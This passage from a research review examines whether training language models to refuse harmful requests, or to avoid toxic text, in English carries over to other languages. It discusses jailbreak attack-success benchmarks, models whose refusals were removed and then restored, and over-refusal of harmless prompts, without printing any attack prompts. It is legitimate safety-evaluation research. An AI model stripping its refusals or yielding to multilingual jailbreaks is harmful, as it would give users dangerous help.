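- Llama 3 was a base model without safety training, while the RefusEU model had once known how to refuse.

English detoxification used more than eight times as many pairs as refusal training. Still, the comparison cannot show that refusal transfers better. It does show that refusal training does not always transfer weakly, since a model about the size of the Llama 2 that Shen and colleagues trained became much safer in Spanish, French and Portuguese after seeing only English refusals.

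### Whether earlier safety training made relearning easy

Meta had safety-trained the original Llama 3.1 models before their refusals were removed. If that training had covered several languages, traces of it might have survived. The models might still have recognised harmful requests in Polish or Spanish and needed only a little English training to refuse them again. RefusEU would then measure how well English training restores an old behaviour, and a model that had never learned to refuse might respond very differently.

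This is plausible because models can represent the harm in a request separately from the decision to refuse it, so removing refusals may leave the recognition of harm intact. Fewer than 3,000 pairs and a very small learning rate were enough to bring refusals back. The removal was also incomplete, since the 8B starting model gave harmful responses to only 26% of the German requests.

The differences between training languages fit this explanation too. Ivanova argues that refusal signals transfer in both directions only among languages in which a model is already well aligned. Of the 12 languages, English had the lowest attack success rate in the original 8B model and was the best language to train on, while Latvian had the highest rate and was the worst. The languages in between follow this pattern less closely. Slovenian, for example, was nearly as unsafe as Latvian in the original model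 but was a much better training language, slightly better than Portuguese.

Yet restoring the original refusals cannot be the whole explanation. The original 8B model gave harmful responses to about 34% of requests in Slovenian and 35% in Latvian. After its refusals were removed and then restored with English-only training, the rates were 2% and 6%. Training on English pairs therefore made the model safer in these languages than it was when Meta released it. Even if every harmful response was in the user's language, harmful responses would make up only about 5% and 12% of the responses in that language. The original model may have recognised many of these requests as harmful without refusing them, and English training may then have strengthened the link between recognition and refusal, which Meta's training had left weak.

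The 70B model fits the idea of restoration better. Meta's version had an attack success rate of 7.4% in Slovenian, and English-only training lowered the altered version's rate only to 19.8%.

A base model offers a cleaner test because it has no earlier safety training to restore. Neuwinger and colleagues trained the base and instruction-tuned versions of Apertus 8B, an open model, on the same data. After supervised training and DPO, the average attack success rate on their translated requests was 1.5% for the version that started as a base model and 1.4% for the other, so earlier instruction tuning made almost no difference. They also report that languages left out of the training data improved nearly as much as those in it.

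So a base model can learn to refuse and extend this to new languages. But these models learned from dozens of languages at once, and Neuwinger and colleagues did not compare them with models trained only in English. The best evidence on training a base model in English alone is still the Llama 2 experiment by Shen and colleagues. Repeating the RefusEU runs with the base version of Llama 3.1 would show how much of the effect depended on Meta's earlier training.

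### When copying safe answers made models less safe

DPO may also have mattered to the RefusEU result. A different method, distillation, had the opposite effect in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026; not the group that searched for safety neurons). In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns to imitate a stronger "teacher". The teacher here, OpenAI's o1-mini, answered about 28,000 prompts from XSafety in ten languages, and three students learned to reproduce its answers through supervised training.

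All three had a higher attack success rate on MultiJail afterwards:

| Student | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 12.5% | 13.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% |

The rise in Llama was too small to distinguish from chance, but repeated runs confirmed the rises in the other two models. Results also worsened in languages that were in the training data. In Gemma, the rate rose by 14 to 19 points at each resource level, so training on a language does not guarantee an improvement in it.

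Zhang and colleagues attribute the result partly to "boundary examples", in which the teacher answers carefully instead of refusing. These include discussions of controversial history and multiple-choice questions about safe and unsafe actions. Another model classed about 33% of the teacher's answers as boundary examples and 57% as simple refusals. Removing the boundary examples limited the damage, and two of the three students became safer than before training. All three students also lost accuracy on mathematics problems, so the training had probably weakened other skills.

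Supervised detoxification backfired in a similar way for Neplenbroek and colleagues. In both cases, the training seems to have weakened what instruction-tuned models had already learned. The results of Neuwinger and colleagues show that supervised training does not always do this.

### Using a model's English behaviour as a guide

Other researchers have tried to transfer refusal without relying on good training examples in every language. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, use the model's own preference for safe English responses as a target for other languages. (They are not the Zhao and colleagues who separated harmfulness from refusal.) They measure this preference by a reward gap. For a request $x$ in language $t$, with a safe response $y_w$ and an unsafe one $y_l$, it is

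$$
G_t=\frac{1}{|y_w|}\log p_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{1}{|y_l|}\log p_\theta(y_l\mid x)
$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response. Dividing by length matters because refusals are usually short and harmful answers long. A gap of zero means that the model finds the two responses equally likely per token.

In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the gap was 1.58 in English, which makes a typical token of the safe response about 4.9 times as probable as one of the unsafe response. In Bengali, it was 0.04, a ratio of only 1.04. The gap closely followed the attack success rate on the same 100 requests:

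| Language | Reward gap | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.58 | 9% |
| Arabic | 0.60 | 15% |
| Chinese | 0.36 | 22% |
| Korean | 0.29 | 50% |
| Swahili | 0.05 | 57% |
| Bengali | 0.04 | 55% |

Gemma 2 showed the same pattern. Some of the difference may come from translation, since the researchers used Google Translate for every language except English. If a translated refusal reads badly, the model will assign it a low probability even if it tends to refuse.

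Multilingual reward gap optimization (MPO) trains the model to minimise $(\beta G_t-G_{\text{en}})^2$, where $G_{\text{en}}$ is the gap for the same pair in English, measured in a frozen copy of the model. Unlike DPO, which keeps pushing the two responses apart, MPO sets a target for how far apart they should be. A second term penalises changes in the model's internal states for English requests, to protect the English behaviour that the other languages are trained to match.

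Zhao and colleagues trained every method on the same 100 pairs in each of seven languages. In Llama 3.1, the average attack success rate on MultiJail fell from 31.9% to 14.7% with DPO and to 6.0% with MPO. In Gemma 2, it fell from 11.0% only to 10.6% with DPO and to 6.8% with MPO. DPO left Llama's Swahili rate on MultiJail unchanged at 37%, even though the training data included Swahili. On another test, the Swahili rate fell from 49% to 18%. DPO can therefore fail in a language even when the training data includes it, so a similar failure after English-only training would not necessarily be a failure of transfer.

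Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, go further and do without example responses altogether. They use the same model as both teacher and student:

1. The student receives a harmful request in, say, Bengali.
2. The teacher receives the same request with its English version, and an instruction to reason in English and then answer in Bengali.
3. Either of them writes a response, depending on the version of the method.
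4. Training makes the student's probabilities for each next token more like the teacher's.

The method gives most weight to tokens where the teacher's prediction is confident and the student's differs. For example, if the teacher gives the first word of a refusal a probability near 100%, that token counts heavily when the student gives it 10% and much less when the student already gives it 95%.

Qin and colleagues report that this method made several models safer than DPO and other standard methods did, including in languages absent from training. It can work only if the model already refuses in English and understands enough of the other language to connect a request in that language with its English equivalent.

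MPO and self-distillation both use requests in other languages, so neither is English-only training in the sense of RefusEU. Their results show that English refusals can be a useful guide in other languages, but not that English examples alone would have the same effect.

### Swahili and the counting of irrelevant replies

European languages make an easy test of transfer, so results in languages such as Swahili matter more for comparing refusal with toxicity reduction. None of these studies tested English-only training in such languages, but some trained on a few languages and tested in others. *LASA* (2026) includes models trained with DPO on English, Chinese and Korean. After training, their attack success rates on MultiJail were 3% and 2% in Thai, which was not in the training data, but 19% and 47% in Swahili. Miao and colleagues found that both of their models were less safe when trained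 only on high-resource languages than when trained on other languages as well. Qwen3 8B still had an attack success rate of 23% on MultiJail.

Qin and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B with DPO on English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, and its attack success rate in Swahili stayed at 94.9%. In the other languages absent from training, the change ranged from a fall of 5 points in Italian to a rise of 3 in Javanese. The rate fell by only 4 points in Arabic and 7 in Bengali, so DPO was not very effective even in these two training languages.

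The Swahili figure is hard to reconcile with the distillation study, which tested the same model on the same requests and also used GPT-4o as the judge. In that study, Zhang and colleagues found an average unsafe rate of 8.0% across Bengali, Swahili and Javanese before training. Even if every unsafe response was in Swahili, the Swahili rate would have been at most 24%.

The most likely reason is how the two groups counted irrelevant replies. Zhang and colleagues put them in a separate category. In the *MPO* study, an attack fails only if the model gives a meaningful refusal, so nonsense seems to count as a successful attack. Under that rule, Qwen2.5 had an attack success rate of 98% in Swahili. If Qin and colleagues followed a similar rule, their 94.9% mostly reflects Qwen3's poor Swahili. Refusal training in another language could hardly change that, so the lack of improvement would be very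 weak evidence about whether refusal transfers.

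## How to compare the two tasks on equal terms

The conflicting Swahili results for Qwen3 8B suggest that differences in scoring alone can produce a contrast as large as the one between refusal and detoxification. A fair comparison of how well the two tasks transfer therefore has to use the same scoring method for both.

### What each refusal score counts

Suppose a model responds to 100 malicious requests with 30 harmful answers, 30 refusals and 40 irrelevant replies. The attack success rate is 30%. The harmful rate leaves out the irrelevant replies, so it is 30 out of 60, or 50%. A researcher who counts everything except a clear refusal as a failure will report a 70% failure rate.

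These scores can also lead to different conclusions about whether training worked. The table uses invented numbers to show two ways training might change the 100 responses.

| | Harmful | Refusals | Irrelevant | Attack success rate | Harmful rate | Share without a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30 | 30 | 40 | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| Model learns to refuse requests it used to misread | 30 | 60 | 10 | 30% | 33% | 40% |
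| Model becomes less coherent | 15 | 15 | 70 | 15% | 50% | 85% |

The attack success rate does not reflect the improvement in the middle row, but it halves in the last row, where the model has learned nothing about refusing. The harmful rate falls only in the middle row.

Toxicity scores have no category for irrelevant text, so if a model continues an angry comment with nonsense, the nonsense counts as non-toxic. The attack success rate also counts nonsense as harmless, which makes it the fairer score to compare with a toxicity score. Comparing Shen and colleagues' harmful rate with Li and colleagues' toxicity probability holds refusal to a stricter standard than detoxification. If researchers publish all three counts for every language, readers can calculate whichever rate they need.

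### From the worst of 25 continuations to a single response

Refusal studies usually judge one response to each request, while toxicity probability depends on the worst of 25 continuations. If every continuation has the same independent chance $p$ of being toxic, the chance $P$ that at least one of the 25 is toxic is

$$
P=1-(1-p)^{25},\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=1-(1-P)^{1/25}
$$

For mGPT before training, $P$ was 46.8%, which gives a $p$ of about 2.5% if every prompt carries the same risk. Prompts differ in practice, so 2.5% is the lowest the average risk could be. If half the prompts never led to toxic text and the other half all carried the same risk, that risk would have to be 10.4% per continuation, for an average of 5.2%. At the extreme, 46.8% of the prompts could lead to toxic text every time and the others never, for an average of 46.8%.

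A rate of harmful responses can also be converted to the scale that detoxification studies use, which counts how many requests get at least one harmful response in 25 attempts. A model that responds harmfully 5% of the time, with the same risk for every request, would do so at least once for 72% of requests, and would look very poor at refusing.

Taking the worst of 25 continuations can also hide an improvement. If the toxic share falls by three quarters, from 20% to 5%, toxicity probability falls only from 99.6% to 72%.

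Li and colleagues report three toxicity measures, and the size of the reduction depends on which one is used. In mGPT, toxicity probability fell by 92% and expected maximum toxicity by 69%. The average toxicity score of all continuations, which does not depend on how many were sampled, fell by 77%, from 0.121 to 0.028. In Aya-23, the same three measures fell by 59%, 46% and 59%.

The simplest remedy is to sample the same number of responses to every malicious request and every toxic opening, then report the share of all responses that are harmful or toxic for each task. Researchers can calculate this share from the scores they already have, without assuming that all prompts are equally risky. They can also report the share of prompts with at least one failure, if they do so for both tasks.

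### Judges that are less accurate in some languages

Automatic judges make two kinds of mistake. They miss some harmful responses and they flag some harmless ones. If $r$ is the true share of harmful responses, $s$ the share of harmful responses that the judge catches, and $f$ the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags, the researcher observes

$$
q=s\,r+f\,(1-r)
$$

When training changes the true share from $r_0$ to $r_1$, the observed change is $(s-f)(r_0-r_1)$. An inaccurate judge therefore makes every improvement look smaller. Suppose training lowers the true share from 60% to 20% in both English and Hausa:

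- In English, the judge catches 95% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. The observed rate falls from 59% to 23%, or by 36 points.
- In Hausa, it catches 70% and wrongly flags 20%. The observed rate falls from 50% to 30%, or by 20 points.

Refusal would seem to transfer to Hausa only about half as well as it really does.

Such differences between languages are likely. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) warns that language models are less consistent judges in low-resource languages, where evaluations often overestimate performance. It also criticises widespread reliance on a single judge. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) concludes that researchers must validate both the judge and the way they prompt it in each language. Shen and colleagues, who used GPT-4 as their judge,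 write that they could not afford a high-quality human evaluation.

Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. When Krasnodębska and colleagues built RefusEU, they had three models label the generated requests and found that more than 90% of the labels matched. But they had designed these requests to be unsafe, and two judges that each called a random 95% of them unsafe would agree 90.5% of the time. The comparison also covered only requests, so it does not show how accurately the models judge responses.

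For languages that Perspective does not cover, researchers can translate the model's text into English and score the translation for toxicity. Lemofouet and colleagues report in their review that Bell and colleagues (2025) found this more accurate than multilingual classifiers in most low-resource languages. But translation can soften an insult, and the review describes a method that Ge and colleagues developed to preserve toxicity in translation.

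The scoring service may also change between tests. Neplenbroek and colleagues note that Perspective's developers retrain it frequently, which makes results harder to reproduce. Researchers can avoid this problem by saving their outputs from before and after training and scoring them all together.

Native speakers are the best check on any judge. They could label a random sample of, say, 200 responses from each model in each language and task, without knowing which model wrote them. Their labels give estimates of $s$ and $f$, and the true rate is then $(q-f)/(s-f)$. In the Hausa example, an observed 50% becomes (0.50 − 0.20) / (0.70 − 0.20), or 60%. Each trained model needs its own sample because a judge may become more accurate if English training leads the model to reply in English.

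### Translated prompts and translated training data

*Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 43 studies and found that many relied solely on automatic translation of existing tests. Some had people check a small subset of the translations.

A bad translation can distort both tests. If a request for help with fraud becomes a question about banking, a helpful answer is no longer harmful. If it becomes nonsense, the model can only give an irrelevant reply. If a toxic opening loses its insult, the model has less toxic text to continue, so its output is less toxic before safety training and toxicity has less room to fall. The two tasks may be affected differently because insults and criminal plans are not equally easy to translate.

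The same translators should therefore prepare the prompts for both tasks, and native speakers should remove any that have lost their meaning before anyone sees the models' responses. Even good translations of English prompts leave out harms that exist mainly in one culture. In their survey, Yong and colleagues give the example of "banana", a harmless word in most places but an insult to some people of Asian descent in South-East Asia. A test also needs some prompts that speakers wrote in their own language, and researchers should report those results separately.

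Translation quality also matters in training, and it can matter more than the amount of data. If the Hausa training pairs are poorly translated, training in Hausa will work badly, and English training will look good by comparison. According to Lemofouet and colleagues, Paul and colleagues (2025) translated preference data into Hindi and found that 40,000 filtered examples worked at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones.

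### Replies in the wrong language

Neplenbroek and colleagues left replies in the wrong language out of their main toxicity scores, while Krasnodębska and colleagues counted English refusals as safe. Applying one rule to refusal and the other to detoxification could create a difference between the tasks.

How much it matters to the user that a reply is in the wrong language also depends on the task. An English refusal of a German request still withholds the harmful help, and some finished models routinely refuse this way. Krasnodębska and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B almost always answered their requests with the same one-sentence apology in English, whatever the language of the request.

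A better method is to label every response for both harm and language, and to calculate percentages from all the responses. For example, of 100 responses to Slovak requests, 5 might be harmful, 35 safe but in English, and 60 safe and in Slovak. Then 5% are harmful, but only 60% are what a Slovak user needs. The same two percentages can be used for both tasks.

### Refusing harmless requests

If English training makes a model refuse 95% of malicious requests in Hausa but also 90% of harmless ones, the model has mostly learned to refuse anything written in Hausa. The 95% rate alone would therefore overstate how well the safety training transferred.

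*LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) shows how much such over-refusal can vary. The study used harmless prompts from OR-Bench, a test of whether models refuse too much. Llama 3.1 8B refused about a third of the French and German prompts about illegal activity, but fewer than a tenth of those about sex. Its average over all five topics was about 17% in French and 16% in German. Adding text that placed the prompts in the context of a supreme court raised these averages to 46% and 52%. In another model, Apertus, the same text had a much weaker effect in German than in French. The researchers read Apertus's German responses to confirm that it had complied and that their software had not missed refusals.

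Measuring over-refusal requires pairing each malicious request with a harmless one on the same subject. For example, a request for help with cheating an elderly neighbour could be paired with one that asks how to protect her from fraud. The difference between the two refusal rates shows how well the model distinguishes malicious requests from harmless ones. A model that refuses 95% of malicious requests and 90% of harmless ones has a difference of 5 percentage points, while one that refuses 80% and 5% has a difference of 75.

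Detoxification needs a similar check, because a model could avoid all abuse by changing the subject whenever a text involves disagreement. Researchers can test for this by giving the model inoffensive openings, including some about conflict, and checking whether it continues them fluently and stays on the subject. Neplenbroek and colleagues measured fluency on everyday sentences, which would seldom lead a model to change the subject.

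### An experiment that crosses task and training language

With fair scoring in place, the experiment itself is simple to describe. For each language outside English, such as Hausa, it compares five models:

- the starting model
- a model trained on English refusal pairs
- a model trained on English detoxification pairs
- a model trained on Hausa refusal pairs
- a model trained on Hausa detoxification pairs

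All five models are tested in Hausa on both refusal and toxicity. The starting model and the two English-trained models can be reused for every language, so each language adds only two models, and 12 languages would require 27.

Choosing a starting model is difficult because a base model ignores too many requests and a finished model may keep traces of earlier safety training. One solution is to train a base model to follow harmless instructions in every tested language, using examples that contain no refusals. The model would then follow requests but have no earlier safety training to recover.

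The two tasks need training sets of the same size. Neplenbroek and colleagues used about 1,100 pairs for debiasing and 25,000 for detoxification. After following both through training, they suggested that the smaller set might have had similar effects if it had been larger.

One task may get stronger training even with equal numbers of pairs, because its pairs may be easier to learn from. Researchers can save copies of each model during training and compare the tasks at points where English refusal and English detoxification have improved by the same proportion. Otherwise, a weak result in Hausa could just mean the training was also weak in English.

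Testing every model on both tasks shows how separate they are. English refusal training greatly reduced toxic responses in RefusEU. If detoxification training also lowers the attack success rate, the model may be learning something that helps with both tasks, or it may be getting worse at writing. The tests of harmless requests and inoffensive openings would help distinguish the two.

Both tasks should use the same languages, drawn from every resource level. This will require new data. About 90% of the safety datasets reviewed by Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues included a language from the best-resourced of six classes, but fewer than 8% included one from the class with almost no digital text. Having people label 200 responses from each of the five models on each test would take 2,000 judgements per language, which is substantial but manageable.

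### The transfer ratio

The transfer ratio is the improvement from English-only training in a language, divided by the improvement from training in that language. If $b$ is the rate of harmful or toxic responses before training, $e$ the rate after English-only training, and $t$ the rate after training in the tested language, the ratio is

$$
T=\frac{b-e}{b-t}
$$

A ratio of 1 means that English examples worked as well as examples in the tested language, and 0 means that they had no effect. The following numbers are invented:

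| Task | Before | After English training | After training in the tested language | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal (harmful responses) | 60% | 20% | 5% | 40 / 55 = 0.73 |
| Detoxification (toxic responses) | 50% | 15% | 10% | 35 / 40 = 0.88 |

In this example, English training improves refusal by 40 points and toxicity by 35. But refusal has the lower ratio, because training in the tested language would have improved it much more.

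The ratio also reduces the effect of inaccurate judges. A judge that halves every observed improvement in Hausa halves both the top and the bottom of the fraction, so the ratio stays the same. This works only if the judge is equally accurate on all three models' responses, which is another reason to have people check each model separately.

The ratio is misleading when training in the tested language barely works. If the attack success rate falls from 60% to 55% after English training and to 54% after Hausa training, the ratio is 5 / 6, or 0.83. That looks like good transfer, although neither model is much safer. In the experiment by Shen and colleagues, neither kind of training reduced the harmful rate in Kamba. The rate rose from 74% to 76% after supervised training in English and to 75% after training in Kamba, which gives a transfer ratio of (−2) / (−1), or 2.

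The ratio is also unstable when the improvements are small. If chance moves the Hausa result from 54% to 57%, the ratio rises from 0.83 to 1.67. Researchers should therefore report both improvements beside the ratio, and calculate it only if training in the tested language had a clear effect. A ratio above 1 also needs checking, since poor training data in the tested language can produce it.

### Testing whether the difference is real

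In the invented example, the rate of harmful responses is 15 points higher after English training than after training in the tested language, while the rate of toxic responses is only 5 points higher. The 10-point difference between these gaps is an interaction, meaning the effect of the training language depends on the task. The crossed experiment has to show whether such an interaction is larger than chance would produce.

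A common way to test for it is a logistic mixed model, which takes account of differences between languages and between prompts. Each response in the analysis comes from a model that learned the task on which it is being tested. For prompt $i$ in language $\ell$, with $p$ now the probability of a harmful or toxic response, the equation is

$$
\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\mu_\ell+\alpha_\ell K+\beta_\ell E+\gamma_\ell KE+v_i
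$$

$K$ is 1 for refusal and 0 for detoxification. $E$ is 1 if the model trained in English and 0 if it trained in the tested language. The term $v_i$ lets prompts differ in difficulty, and the subscript $\ell$ gives each language its own values of the other terms. The interaction is the average of $\gamma_\ell$ over languages, and it is zero if English data fall short of native data by the same amount in both tasks.

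The left side of the equation is the logarithm of the odds, which are the probability of a failure divided by the probability of no failure. In the invented example, the odds of a harmful response are 0.25 after English training and 0.053 after training in the tested language, a ratio of 4.75. For toxic responses, the ratio is 1.59. If we ignore differences between prompts, $\gamma$ is $\log(4.75/1.59)$, or about 1.1.

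### Why languages count as a sample

An experiment with 1,000 prompts per task in each of 12 languages produces many responses but tests only 12 languages, which is a small sample for judging how well refusal transfers to other languages in general.

Suppose the average interaction is 10 points, as in the example, but its standard deviation across languages is 15 points. If researchers treat all the responses as independent, they get a 95% confidence interval of about 9 to 11 points, which looks conclusive, but if they treat the 12 languages as the sample, they get about 0.5 to 19.5 points. Doubling the number of prompts would hardly change this wider interval, but doubling the number of languages to 24 would shrink it to about 4 to 16 points.

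The prompts are also a sample. When every language uses translations of the same requests, a few unusual requests can shift the results in every language at once. Results also vary by chance between training runs, because the same data can produce somewhat different models. Li and colleagues averaged their mGPT results over five runs, which is a good standard for the other models too.

Some published tests have a narrower scope. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* used McNemar's test, which compares responses to the same prompts under two conditions and uses only the prompts where the outcome changed. It is suitable for testing whether a model refuses more in French or in German, but it cannot show what would happen in other languages.

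The languages should also come from different families where possible, because results in related languages such as Spanish, Portuguese and Italian are not independent confirmations.

An average across languages can hide one in which a model is much less safe. In their survey, Yong and colleagues rescored the models in the XSafety audit by each model's worst language. ChatGPT was safer than PaLM 2 on average, but it scored lower in its worst language, with 62.6 out of 100 compared with PaLM 2's 70.1. The crossed experiment should therefore report every language separately as well as the average.

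### How the choice of scale can change the answer

The task in which English training carries over better may depend on whether the gap between English training and training in the tested language is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. In another invented example, English refusal training leaves 40% of responses harmful, while training in the tested language leaves 20%. English detoxification leaves 8% of responses toxic, while detoxification in the tested language leaves 2%. The gap is larger for refusal in percentage points (20 against 6), but larger for detoxification as a ratio (four times against twice).

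English training falls short by 20 percentage points for refusal and by only 6 for detoxification, so refusal seems to transfer worse. But detoxification seems to transfer worse when failures are compared proportionally, because English training leaves twice as many for refusal and four times as many for detoxification. The logistic model also shows worse transfer for detoxification, with the odds of failure 2.7 times as high for refusal and 4.3 times as high for detoxification.

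Both scales are valid. Percentage points show how many more people would receive harmful text. Proportions may better reflect how training works if it tends to remove a certain fraction of the remaining failures. But researchers who choose a scale after seeing the results can pick the one that supports the conclusion they prefer, so they should name their main scale in advance and report the other as well.

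If English training is worse than training in the tested language for refusal but better for detoxification, the two gaps have opposite signs on any scale that keeps the rates in the same order. Such a result would be much stronger evidence that the tasks differ than one that depends on the choice of scale.

### What each explanation predicts

The crossed experiment uses the same training method throughout, so it can separate the effect of the task from the effect of the language. Testing the third explanation requires a few more runs, in which the same model learns each task by supervised training or from broad preference data like that of Shen and colleagues.

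| Explanation | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages | Other training methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tasks differ | Refusal transfers less well than detoxification | Refusal transfers less well than detoxification | The gap between tasks remains |
| The languages differ | Both tasks transfer well | Both tasks transfer poorly | Both tasks still transfer worse to low-resource languages |
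| The experiments differ | Both tasks transfer about equally well under the same method | Both tasks transfer about equally well under the same method | Transfer changes with the method, and a gap appears when the tasks use different ones |

Both kinds of training could also fail in low-resource languages, whatever language the examples are in. The transfer ratio would then be meaningless, but if training in Hausa itself improved both tasks only slightly, that would support the view that the model learned too little Hausa in pretraining.

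Each explanation may be partly right. Refusal could transfer to Spanish as well as detoxification does, but transfer much less well to Hausa. This would suggest that a model needs a better command of a language to recognize a harmful intention than to avoid writing abusive text. Finding such a pattern reliably would take more than 12 languages, because with only four at each resource level, one or two unusual languages could be mistaken for a general trend.

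### How close published studies come

Krasnodębska and colleagues ran much of the refusal half of this experiment. In their single-language runs with the 8B model, transfer ratios ranged from 0.94 in French to 1.07 in Portuguese.

The ratios are close to 1 partly because almost all of the training worked. In French, English training cut the attack success rate by a factor of about 12 and French training by a factor of about 44, yet both removed more than 90% of the harmful responses. In Portuguese, English training cut the rate by a factor of 195 and Portuguese training by a factor of only 14. Training on only a few hundred pairs might have left enough harmful responses to show clearer differences between languages.

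The study still lacks detoxification training, refusal rates for harmless requests, and any language as poorly resourced as Hausa.

The detoxification studies lack a different part of the design: training in the tested languages. Li et al. and Neplenbroek et al. used DPO only on English pairs, so a transfer ratio cannot be calculated from their results. Neplenbroek et al. did compare two tasks in the same models, but they compared detoxification with reducing stereotypes, not with refusing malicious requests.

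Completing the European part of the experiment would take only 12 more training runs. Researchers could take 2,889 of the existing English detoxification pairs, translate them into the 11 other languages of RefusEU, and train the same 8B starting model separately on each of the 12 languages. RTP-LX has toxicity prompts in all 12. Perspective does not cover Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian or Latvian, so native speakers would have to check the scoring in those languages.
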